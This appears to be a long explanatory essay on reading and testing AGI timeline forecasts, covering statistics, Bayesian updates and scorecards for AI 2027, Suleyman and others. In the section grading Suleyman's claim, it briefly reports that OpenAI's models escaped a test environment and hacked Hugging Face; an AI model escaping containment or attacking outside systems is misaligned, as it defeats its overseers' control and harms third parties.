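Comparing bets is a good way to find a forecaster's probabilities. Someone who would rather win a prize if AGI arrives within three generations than if a coin lands heads must think AGI is more than 50% likely to arrive by then. Once the outcome is known, anyone can calculate the forecast's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A single score is mostly luck, so judging a forecaster takes many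 of them.

Some forecasters fit a curve instead of filling in a table. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which models when AI would match the best programmers, fits lognormal distributions to most of its 80% intervals. A lognormal distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor. Its median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. For an 80% interval from two to five generations, the median is √(2 × 5), or about 3.2 generations.

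The curve also implies a less than 0.1% chance that AGI takes more than ten generations. Few people who say "two to five" would bet a thousand to one against that, so a smooth curve can imply beliefs the forecaster doesn't hold. It also assigns no probability to AGI never arriving, so that outcome needs a separate probability.

### Median, mode, mean and interval

The median is where the running total reaches 50%, which is three generations in the illustration. The mode is the most likely number, and two and three generations tie for it at 20% each.

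The mean is undefined because AGI may never arrive, and counting "never" as an infinite wait would make the mean infinite. The mean is 2.9 generations for the cases in which AGI arrives within five, but quoting only that figure would leave out the 30% chance that AGI takes longer or never arrives.

An 80% interval runs from the generation where the running total reaches 10% to the one where it reaches 90%. In the illustration, the interval starts at one generation and ends somewhere beyond five, or has no upper end if the total never reaches 90%. The forecaster should report this full range, even though it sounds less impressive than "two to five".

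Converting the illustration into dates requires a second distribution, for the length of a generation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every generation takes 12 months and a 50% chance that every generation takes 24 months. Three years is long enough for three of the shorter generations, which gives a 50% chance of AGI, but only one complete longer generation, which gives 10%. The overall chance of AGI within three years is the average, 30%.

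| By December | Chance with 12-month generations | Chance with 24-month generations | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 2028 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 2029 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 2030 | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 2031 | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The chance of AGI is therefore 30% within three years and 50% within five. Multiplying the median of three generations by the average length of 18 months would give 4.5 years, half a year too early. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland explains that setting every input of the AI Futures Project's model to its median sometimes gives a date well away from the median of the full simulation.

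The most likely dates in the illustration are December 2028 and December 2030, at 15% each, as long as the last 30% is spread thinly over later generations and "never". A forecaster could therefore truthfully call 2028 one of the most likely years for AGI while giving an 80% chance that it won't arrive by the end of that year.

### How people misread "AI 2027"

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028, though many people took the title as the team's median. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 during the writing. The team kept the title because 2027 was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. The other co-authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning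 about a 20% chance that events would move at least that quickly.

Lifland gave much the same history in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), and said the whole team had considered 2027 one of the most likely years or close to it. The team disclosed the difference between their most likely year and their medians at publication, but the scenario itself put it in a footnote, which few readers of a dramatic story will check. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note near the top of *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

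Confusing the mode with the median then distorted news coverage. According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the results of its new model with the old mode, 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, so measuring from 2027 overstates the change by a year.

A detailed scenario is also likely to run faster than its authors' median forecast if they write it one period at a time, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues did, and choose the likeliest next event each time. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious delay. No delay is the likeliest outcome at each step, so the story contains none, but the chance of getting through all ten steps without a serious delay is only 35%.

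By November 2026, the project's forecasters had moved their median forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, which made the common reading nearly correct.

### Why the late side is longer

AGI can't arrive before today, but it can arrive arbitrarily late, so most distributions for its date have a long right tail. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, uses the example of Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027, three years before the median, to some time after 2050, more than 20 years after it.

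Ord's own distribution is wider still. It forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world and would double the rate of scientific progress, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. In August 2026 he told interviewer Robert Wiblin that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

Part of the skew arises because forecasters are unsure by a factor rather than by a fixed number of months. Lifland estimated that AI would need a median of 3 months to progress from small software projects to complex ones, with an 80% interval from half a month to 18 months. In a lognormal distribution fitted to those figures, the most likely time is under two weeks and the mean is about eight months. The median, most likely time and mean all describe the same belief, and a journalist could report any of them as the estimate.

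The AI Futures Project points out that computing power and the number of researchers are likely to grow more slowly in later years. The same uncertainty about how much progress AGI requires then covers more calendar time, which makes the tail of the forecast even longer. If AGI begins to look further away, forecasters may therefore become less sure of the date, even though they have more evidence.

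### Errors that repeat in every generation

The illustration assumed that all generations take 12 months or all take 24. Tossing a separate coin for each generation would instead assume that the errors are independent, so long and short generations would mostly cancel out.

The difference is large over five generations. If they all have the same length, they take five years or ten, with equal chances. With a separate coin for each, the 80% interval shrinks to between six and nine years, and the chance of finishing in five years falls from 50% to 3%. The general formula for the spread is

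standard deviation of the total = σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of one generation's length, n is the number of generations, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Here σ is 6 months and n is 5. The total has a standard deviation of 13 months if ρ is 0, 23 months if ρ is 0.5, and 30 months if ρ is 1.

A high correlation is more realistic. If chips are scarce, or if AI speeds up research less than a forecaster expected, the same error affects successive generations. When Lifland and Jurkovic divided part of the route to a superhuman coder into seven gaps, they gave the gaps a positive correlation, because if one ability proves easy to achieve, the others probably will too. The chance that all seven gaps fall in the shortest tenth of their ranges would be one in ten million if they were independent and one in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

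Assuming independence also made the range narrower for ten medium-sized breakthroughs than for three big ones. If one cause, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, can delay all ten, much of that precision is lost.

The number of generations and their length may also be correlated. A shortage of compute could make each generation longer and reduce the progress it brings, so that reaching AGI takes more generations. The illustration treats the two as unrelated for simplicity, which makes its range of dates too narrow at both ends.

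### Combining several methods

A forecaster who has extrapolated task lengths, estimated compute and counted missing breakthroughs will have several distributions. The usual way to combine them is to take a weighted average of their probabilities. Some weight should go to the possibility that all the methods are wrong. The next table shows one way to arrive at the illustration's totals.

| If this is right | Weight | AGI within one generation | Within three | Within five | More than five, or never |
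|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | 50% | 15% | 70% | 90% | 10% |
| Breakthroughs are missing | 30% | 5% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Both methods are wrong | 20% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 80% |
| Mixture | 100% | 10% | 50% | 70% | 30% |

For five generations, the calculation is 0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%, or 70%. Averaging the medians wouldn't work, since the probability in the third row doesn't reach 50% within five generations and may never reach it.

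The rows are worth publishing along with the mixture. A reader who thinks breakthroughs are certainly missing can use 70% instead of disputing the weights. The mixture also hides disagreement between methods, because 70% could come from three methods that all give 70% or from methods that range from 20% to 90%. Lifland and colleagues reported a separate date for each method in their November 2026 forecasts, so someone who distrusts employees' reports of their own productivity can ignore the dates that depend on them.

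The weights come from judgment, though a computer simulation can make them look more scientific than they are. In 2025 Lifland gave 45% to steady exponential growth in AI's time horizon, 45% to accelerating growth and 10% to slowing growth, while Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuition, because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

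A forecast should give some weight to the possibility that all of its models are wrong. Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his overall median was 2030 because the models might be flawed or leave something out. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, made a similar adjustment, from 2032 to 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that people working inside a model find it hard to consider every factor. Within about a month, corrections suggested by readers had moved the medians of Lifland's models to 2029 and 2030. They also moved the late end of one 80% interval, which had made no allowance for mistakes in the model, from 2039 to 2052.

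Models can also predict dates that are too late. In January 2026, Lifland put automated coding 1.5 years later than his newer model did, but AI that outperforms top experts 1.5 years earlier, because he thought the model underestimated how much AI would speed up progress once coding was automated. By November, METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up progress was well above the model's forecast. The share for "wrong" should therefore include surprisingly early dates as well as late ones. In the table, the 5% within one generation covers the early dates.

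This share has a large effect on the result. Raising it from 20% to 40%, while shrinking the other weights in proportion, lowers the chance of AGI within three generations from 50% to 41%, and within five from 70% to 58%.

Adding methods or forecasters helps less than it seems to when they share data. Two methods that extrapolate METR's time horizons will both be wrong if that trend doesn't hold. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about forecasters and AI companies, who share social networks and incentives. Ten forecasters who read each other's posts provide less information than ten independent ones, and treating their forecasts as independent makes the mixture too narrow.

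### Scenarios instead of probabilities

Some planners prefer not to state a distribution. Policy researchers call uncertainty "deep" when experts disagree about how the world works, and not only about which numbers to use in an agreed model. The debate over whether current methods can reach AGI is a clear example.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts to build scenarios rather than debating precise probabilities. They rate the robustness of compute and investment trends as high, but that of predictions of specific dates as low, because such predictions have no track record and depend heavily on their inputs. They cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI, which found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

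Planning for AGI can follow the model of defense planning. Governments prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without waiting for experts to agree on the odds, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and requires preparation. O'Reilly's *What If?* describes the general method, in which planners imagine radically different futures and look for strategies that would work in all of them. They might consider AGI arriving before the early 2030s, in the late 2030s or 2040s after some new ideas, or after 2050 by a different route. Independent experts who can test AI systems would be useful in all three cases.

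Sarma and colleagues also point out that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a policy would change that figure. This is a good reason to state separate probabilities with and without the policy, but not to stop using probabilities.

Ord starts from the same uncertainty but wants people to express it as a broad probability distribution and base their decisions on that. He warns that uncertainty doesn't entitle people to assume whichever plausible date they prefer. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also argues against waiting for certainty, because the uncertainty probably won't be resolved until it is too late to prepare.

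A government can't prepare fully for every scenario, so it has to judge how probable each one is when deciding how much to spend on it. Even calling a scenario "plausible" is a rough statement about its probability. Ord used to think there might not be enough time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. He now puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about one in five, so the book would probably be in time. On the illustration's figures, the chance of being too late is one in two, so a writer might sensibly choose something quicker.

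Ord's argument is stronger, but the probabilities need only be as precise as the decision requires. A precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent is worth buying at any probability above 10%, so it doesn't matter whether the chance of AGI within three years is 20% or 30%. No current forecast of AGI is precise enough to justify a plan that makes sense at 32% but not at 28%. Scenarios are more useful for working out what to do in each future, which a list of percentages can't show.

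### A template

A complete estimate fits in one paragraph. The version below uses the illustration's numbers, and a forecaster can replace everything in brackets.

> As of [December 2026], I give AGI a [10%] chance of arriving within one more generation, [50%] within three and [70%] within five. The remaining [30%] covers more than five generations and the possibility that this route never leads to AGI. AGI here means [a system that passes the test of 400 week-long assignments done at a computer]. A generation is [a gain of 17 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index], counted from [today's best public score of 173]. I think generations are equally likely to take [12 months or 24 months]. I also think [an error in one will repeat in the others]. This gives a [30%] chance of AGI by [December 2029] and [50%] by [December 2031]. My 80% interval runs from [December 2028] to [some time after December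 2036]. If [current trends continue], the chance within five generations is [90%]. If [breakthroughs are missing], it is [70%]. I give a [20%] chance that both methods are wrong, in which case the chance within five generations is [20%]. These figures [include] the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. I will update them in [June 2027] and keep this version public.

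## What data would confirm or refute an estimate

Forecasters can test an estimate of two to five generations without waiting until 2034. If AGI is one generation away, the next model should do most of what current models can't, whereas if it is ten away, the next model will probably make little progress on the hardest problems. Each new generation is therefore evidence about the whole estimate, provided forecasters write down what they expect before they see it.

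### Updating on one new generation

Bayes' rule turns such evidence into new probabilities. Each hypothesis starts with a probability, called its prior, and gives some chance to the result that then occurs:

updated probability = prior × chance of the result / total of these products for all hypotheses

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster assigns priors of 30%, 30% and 40% to three hypotheses about how many generations remain. The next generation, meaning a model that scores 190 on the ECI, 17 points above today's best, then arrives but shows no gain on long, judgment-heavy work, such as running a research project for a week with little guidance. That would be surprising if AGI were close, but not if it were far away.

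| Generations until AGI | Prior | Chance of no gain | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 30% | 20% | 6% | 11% |
| Three to five | 30% | 50% | 15% | 28% |
| More than five, or a new method | 40% | 80% | 32% | 60% |

The products add up to 53%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The chance of AGI within two generations falls by almost two thirds, to 11%. Some chance remains because one generation could gain nothing and the next a great deal. One generation has now passed without AGI, so the 11% is the chance that the next model is AGI.

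A clear gain would have moved the forecaster the other way. If the probability of a clear gain is 80%, 50% and 20% under the three hypotheses, their updated probabilities are 51%, 32% and 17%. The two possible updates for "one or two", weighted by how likely each result was, average 0.53 × 11% + 0.47 × 51%, or 30%, which is the prior. Forecasters can use this to check their reasoning, because anyone who would become more confident of early AGI whatever the next model did isn't testing their estimate.

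A result that every hypothesis predicts barely changes their probabilities, however impressive it is. Suppose we learn only that a model has reached 190 on the ECI on schedule, and that this had a 95%, 90% and 80% chance under the three hypotheses. Their probabilities move from 30%, 30% and 40% to about 33%, 31% and 37%. Most benchmark records announced on launch day are evidence of this kind.

A noisy test also weakens the update. If models succeed on about 30% of tasks and the test has 100 tasks, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so a real gain of five points could easily go undetected. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 3.2 points, which is small enough to make a ten-point gain clear.

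Counting the same evidence twice moves an estimate too far. OpenAI's success rates and the time horizons calculated from them come from the same records. In the illustration, a forecaster who treated them as two independent failures would cut the probability of "one or two" generations from 30% to 3% instead of 11%.

Redwood Research updated its forecast in this way after GPT-5. It had thought that AI might reach eight-hour tasks by then, and GPT-5 fell well short. Redwood cut its probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, which amounts to treating the evidence as 1.9 times as likely if automation comes after that date as if it comes before. It lowered its probability for 2033 only from 50% to 45%, which makes sense because the lack of a big jump in 2025 matters most for forecasts that needed one soon. Steady progress also made it somewhat more believable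 that the trend would last.

Redwood Research also made forecasts that can be used to test its update. It expected the 50% horizon to double about every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5's 3.6 hours, that gives about 20 hours by October 2026, whereas Benjamin Todd estimates 30 to 40 hours for the best models. Redwood gave a 25% chance of month-long tasks at 80% success by the start of 2028. Starting from the nine hours that benchmarks implied in October, doubling every 3.6 months would reach month-long tasks within about a month of that date. The 2025 cut was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but at least part of it should now be reversed.

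How much a forecaster should revise an estimate also depends on what they already knew. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's figure for Anthropic was far higher, but six weeks earlier Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Anyone who believed that document should have revised their estimate then and needed a smaller revision in November.

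### Observations worth collecting

The table lists six observations about which the hypotheses make different predictions. The thresholds are suggestions, and a forecaster who prefers others should set them before the next results come in.

| Observation | Latest reading | Would shorten the estimate | Would lengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain per named generation | 17 ECI points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | More than 24 points from GPT-6 to GPT-7 | Fewer than 10 points |
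| Gain per tenfold compute | A time horizon 2.8 times as long | At least 4 times as long | Less than twice as long |
| Horizon on real work at 80% success | 16 minutes at OpenAI | Over an hour by the end of 2027 | Still under 30 minutes |
| Learning on the job | GPT-6 Astra loses what it learns when a session ends | A copy with a month's experience beats a fresh one | No difference between the copies |
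| Success without human help | 35% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks | Above 66% by May 2027 | Below 45% |
| Share of paid work done unaided | No reliable figure | 10% of a random sample of paid computer work by the end of 2027 | Under 1%, even if people use AI more |

The first row works only if a generation means a named model. Someone who defines a generation as a gain of 17 ECI points should instead watch how long each one takes. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, compared with 14 on Epoch AI's trend. The difference is too small to change an estimate much.

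Measuring how much models improve with each tenfold increase in compute requires training figures that companies rarely publish. Companies could instead release results for a small and a large model built with the same methods. This would let researchers compare the two, as Meta's Llama family did.

The 66% figure for success without help assumes that the present pace continues. From March to October, the odds of success on these tasks rose from 0.15 to 0.54, a factor of 3.6. Another seven months at that pace would bring the odds to 1.9, or a success rate of 66%. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rate understates progress, so a fixed set of tasks would be a better test.

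To test whether a model can learn on the job, an employer could have one copy work on a project for a month, free to keep any notes, and then give the same new assignments to that copy and a fresh one. A person with a month's experience would nearly always beat a newcomer. If the experienced copy does too, models have gained much of the memory they lacked, whether or not anyone has changed how they store it.

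In paid work, it is hard to separate what AI does unaided from what it helps a person do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at 5.7% at the end of 2025. That share could rise to 50% while a person still checks every result, so it is weak evidence about AGI.

One of OpenAI's internal survey questions is worth repeating every few months. The company asked 101 research employees what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. An answer of 100% would come close to meeting the definition of a superhuman AI researcher, since it would mean preferring the AI to the whole team. Because respondents didn't actually have to give anything up, the trend in their answers is more informative than the level.

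OpenAI also asked its researchers who had the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those in post-training and safety credited all of these ideas to people. Some in pretraining had worked out solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas. If AI supplies most of the main ideas for GPT-7, that would be strong evidence for a short estimate.

METR has proposed a measure of AI progress that includes cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that the "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which a 1% speed-up costs people about $2,500. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each. The best two, GPT-5.5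 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%, and horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and contestants had already found most of the easy gains. But a horizon of $100,000 on several such projects would be hard to explain if AGI were far away.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments agree on triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also recommend more frequent monitoring, because yearly reviews would come too late if AGI arrives in the late 2020s. Both example triggers can only move a forecast earlier, so a plan also needs one that would move it later, such as two generations in a row with no gain in reliability on real work.

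### How claims about generations have done

Mustafa Suleyman's June 2024 claim is the easiest to check, because its two-year forecast period has ended. In his full answer, quoted in Digital Trends' *The Microsoft AI CEO just dropped a huge hint about GPT-5* (2024), he said that consistent action in new environments would take "not one but two orders of magnitude more computation of training the models", which meant GPT-6 scale. He expected "two years before we have systems that can really take action". He meant modest autonomy, with agents working in "narrow lanes".

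His compute forecast was close. Two orders of magnitude above GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁷ operations, and the unofficial estimate for the leading models of spring 2026 is 1.3 × 10²⁷. GPT-6 Astra arrived 27 months after he spoke. AI systems can take action, sometimes where their owners don't want them to. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

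Agents are still inconsistent. OpenAI's can do most of the monitoring of training runs, but they succeed at only 29% of tasks that involve building environments to train and test models. He seems to have been right about when agents would work in narrow domains, but too optimistic about their reliability. He was also probably wrong that basic agents needed so much more compute, since GPT-5 could already complete several-hour software tasks with less training compute than GPT-4.5.

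Outsiders can count the generations in "two to five generations", but they have to decide whether to include upgrades. Blackwell Ultra, which followed the GB200 in 2025, is an upgrade of the same design. Vera Rubin, which began shipping in August 2026, is a new design. Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap has an upgraded Rubin in 2027 and another new design, Feynman, in 2028. If upgrades count, two generations have passed since the GB200 and the fifth would come in about 2029. If only new designs count, one has passed, and at two years each the fifth would come in 2034. Suleyman's 18 to 24 months per generation fits the second count better.

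Neither count refutes Suleyman yet. His claim that the GB200 would not be enough could fail first. Rubin began shipping only a month before GPT-6 Astra came out, so Astra can't have been trained on it. If Astra is AGI, as Greg Brockman believes, then Suleyman was too pessimistic. He was not too pessimistic by his own 2024 definition of AGI, which included physical labor.

The deadline in Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for AGI by 2027 is still a year away. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades his main predictions as three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The clearly wrong one was that open-source models would fade. The scorecard also lists in advance what evidence would change each verdict, so readers can check its grading. By spring 2026, effective compute had grown by 3.4 of the 5 orders of magnitude he predicted, which is on schedule.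 But this growth can't settle his central claim, that it will produce an AI able to do a researcher's job.

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains many numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared how far each quantity had moved with how far its scenario said it would. Overall, progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but 7 of the 15 concerned compute, so the forecasters averaged by category. Their choice of the lower figure makes the grading more believable.

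The scenario's takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, runs through 2027, or from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from December 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters expected compute and staff to grow more slowly later on, so they put the range at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The grade looked quite different within nine months. The speed-up from AI was behind the *AI 2027* scenario in early 2026 but five months ahead of it by November. Task length is still far behind. The scenario's pace implied an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, and the actual horizon of nine hours is 3.7 doublings short of that, or 13 months at the recent rate. Two of the scenario's most important measures therefore differ by a year and a half, which a single percentage for its overall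 accuracy would hide.

### Forecasts that came too late, and too early

Many forecasts on smaller questions can already be checked. Todd scored a set of them in October 2026, including his own on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes another set, from a survey by the website AI Digest.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
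|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, more than most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most of the panel: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
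| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), end of 2025 | AI Digest's respondents: 88% | 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027*: 85% | 74.5% |

Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, but that formal validation could take years. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt had predicted such progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

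Todd says his forecasts were too low partly because he made the easy mistake of adding percentage points where he should have multiplied. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, an equal step from 10% would take it to about 20%, but he tended to expect something closer to 12%. He had also assumed that the faster progress since 2024 would partly fade.

These misses are only weak evidence against the panel's date for AGI. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. If benchmark scores rise quickly while paid work changes slowly, a forecaster who was wrong about FrontierMath may still be right about when AGI will arrive.

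A forecast can also look wrong when it is still reasonable. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses a forecast that its author, a METR employee, made in January 2026 for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and the median looked much too low. But Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is still within the forecast's range of about 15 to 40 hours.

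The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, has a longer record than most forecasters. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, each for the following year, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not. The latest ten did worse, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses, according to Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). Since a careful forecaster who chooses the questions and looks only a year ahead is fully right about half the time, nobody predicting AGI several generations ahead should expect to do better.

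Company leaders have tended to predict AI progress too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which didn't happen across the industry. Todd suggests that what AI executives expect in six months usually takes six to 18 months. This correction is useful for short forecasts but may not hold for forecasts of AGI. Academics have also been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

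The oldest pattern in AI forecasting is that human-level AI stays about the same number of years away. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions about AI and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The predictions of this kind from the 1960s and 1970s have failed. Twenty years is a convenient choice because it is near enough to sound important but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. These failures don't show that today's forecasts are wrong, since many of the early ones had no measurements behind them, and current forecasts at least rest on trends that new data could contradict.

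Forecasts can also swing too much. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る* (一色, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, which put automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, about four years later than the previous model had. Eleven months later, the project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A rough test for overreaction is to add up the squared changes in a forecaster's probability. If the forecaster starts at p and updates consistently until the question is settled, the total should average p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50%. Going from 50% to 20% and then to 60% already reaches that total (0.09 + 0.16) before the outcome is known. Doing so once may be bad luck, but a forecaster who does it on question after question is overreacting to news.

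### How a claim escapes refutation

Forecasters most often avoid being proved wrong by changing the definition of what they predicted. OpenAI has had several tests of AGI, and Suleyman's target became easier between 2024 and 2026. Altman said in October 2025 that an "intern-level AI research assistant" was plausible by September 2026. OpenAI announced on time that it had one, which may well be true, but the company judged this by its own description of what an intern does. Altman's next target is "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, which leaves more than a year for somebody outside OpenAI to write a test.

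The newest edition of Benaich's report has the same problem. One of its nine predictions is "AGI 2027", which Lee points out has no definition. The report's rules require a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, not just the easiest, but that rule can't be applied here because the prediction states no conditions.

A change of unit can be hard to notice. Suleyman counted chip generations in 2024 and orders of magnitude in 2026. Both units are reasonable, but a listener can't tell whether three orders of magnitude is more or less than the one to four chip generations still left in his original range by 2026. A forecaster who changes units should restate the old estimate in the new unit, so others can see whether the estimated distance to AGI has shrunk.

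Forecasters can also restart the count with every release. A forecaster who said AGI was two generations away at GPT-5 and says the same at GPT-6 has either learned something discouraging or failed to update the count. The estimate should drop by one with each release unless the forecaster gives a reason why it didn't.

Skeptics can avoid refutation in the same ways. The claim that language models will never reach AGI without a new method can't be refuted if every advance that works counts as a new method, and the argument over OpenAI's o3 shows how easily that happens. Yann LeCun's claim about an object on a moving table was much better, because he predicted a specific failure and GPT-4 could refute the prediction.

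A forecaster can prevent all these escapes by attaching the claim to a fixed scale. If a generation is 17 ECI points and the count starts from today's best score of 173, "two to five generations" becomes a prediction that AGI will arrive when the best model scores between 207 and 258 on the December 2026 version of the index. Those numbers stay the same whatever developers name their models. If the forecaster later changes the definition or unit, the result is a new forecast, and the old one stays open until somebody can score it.
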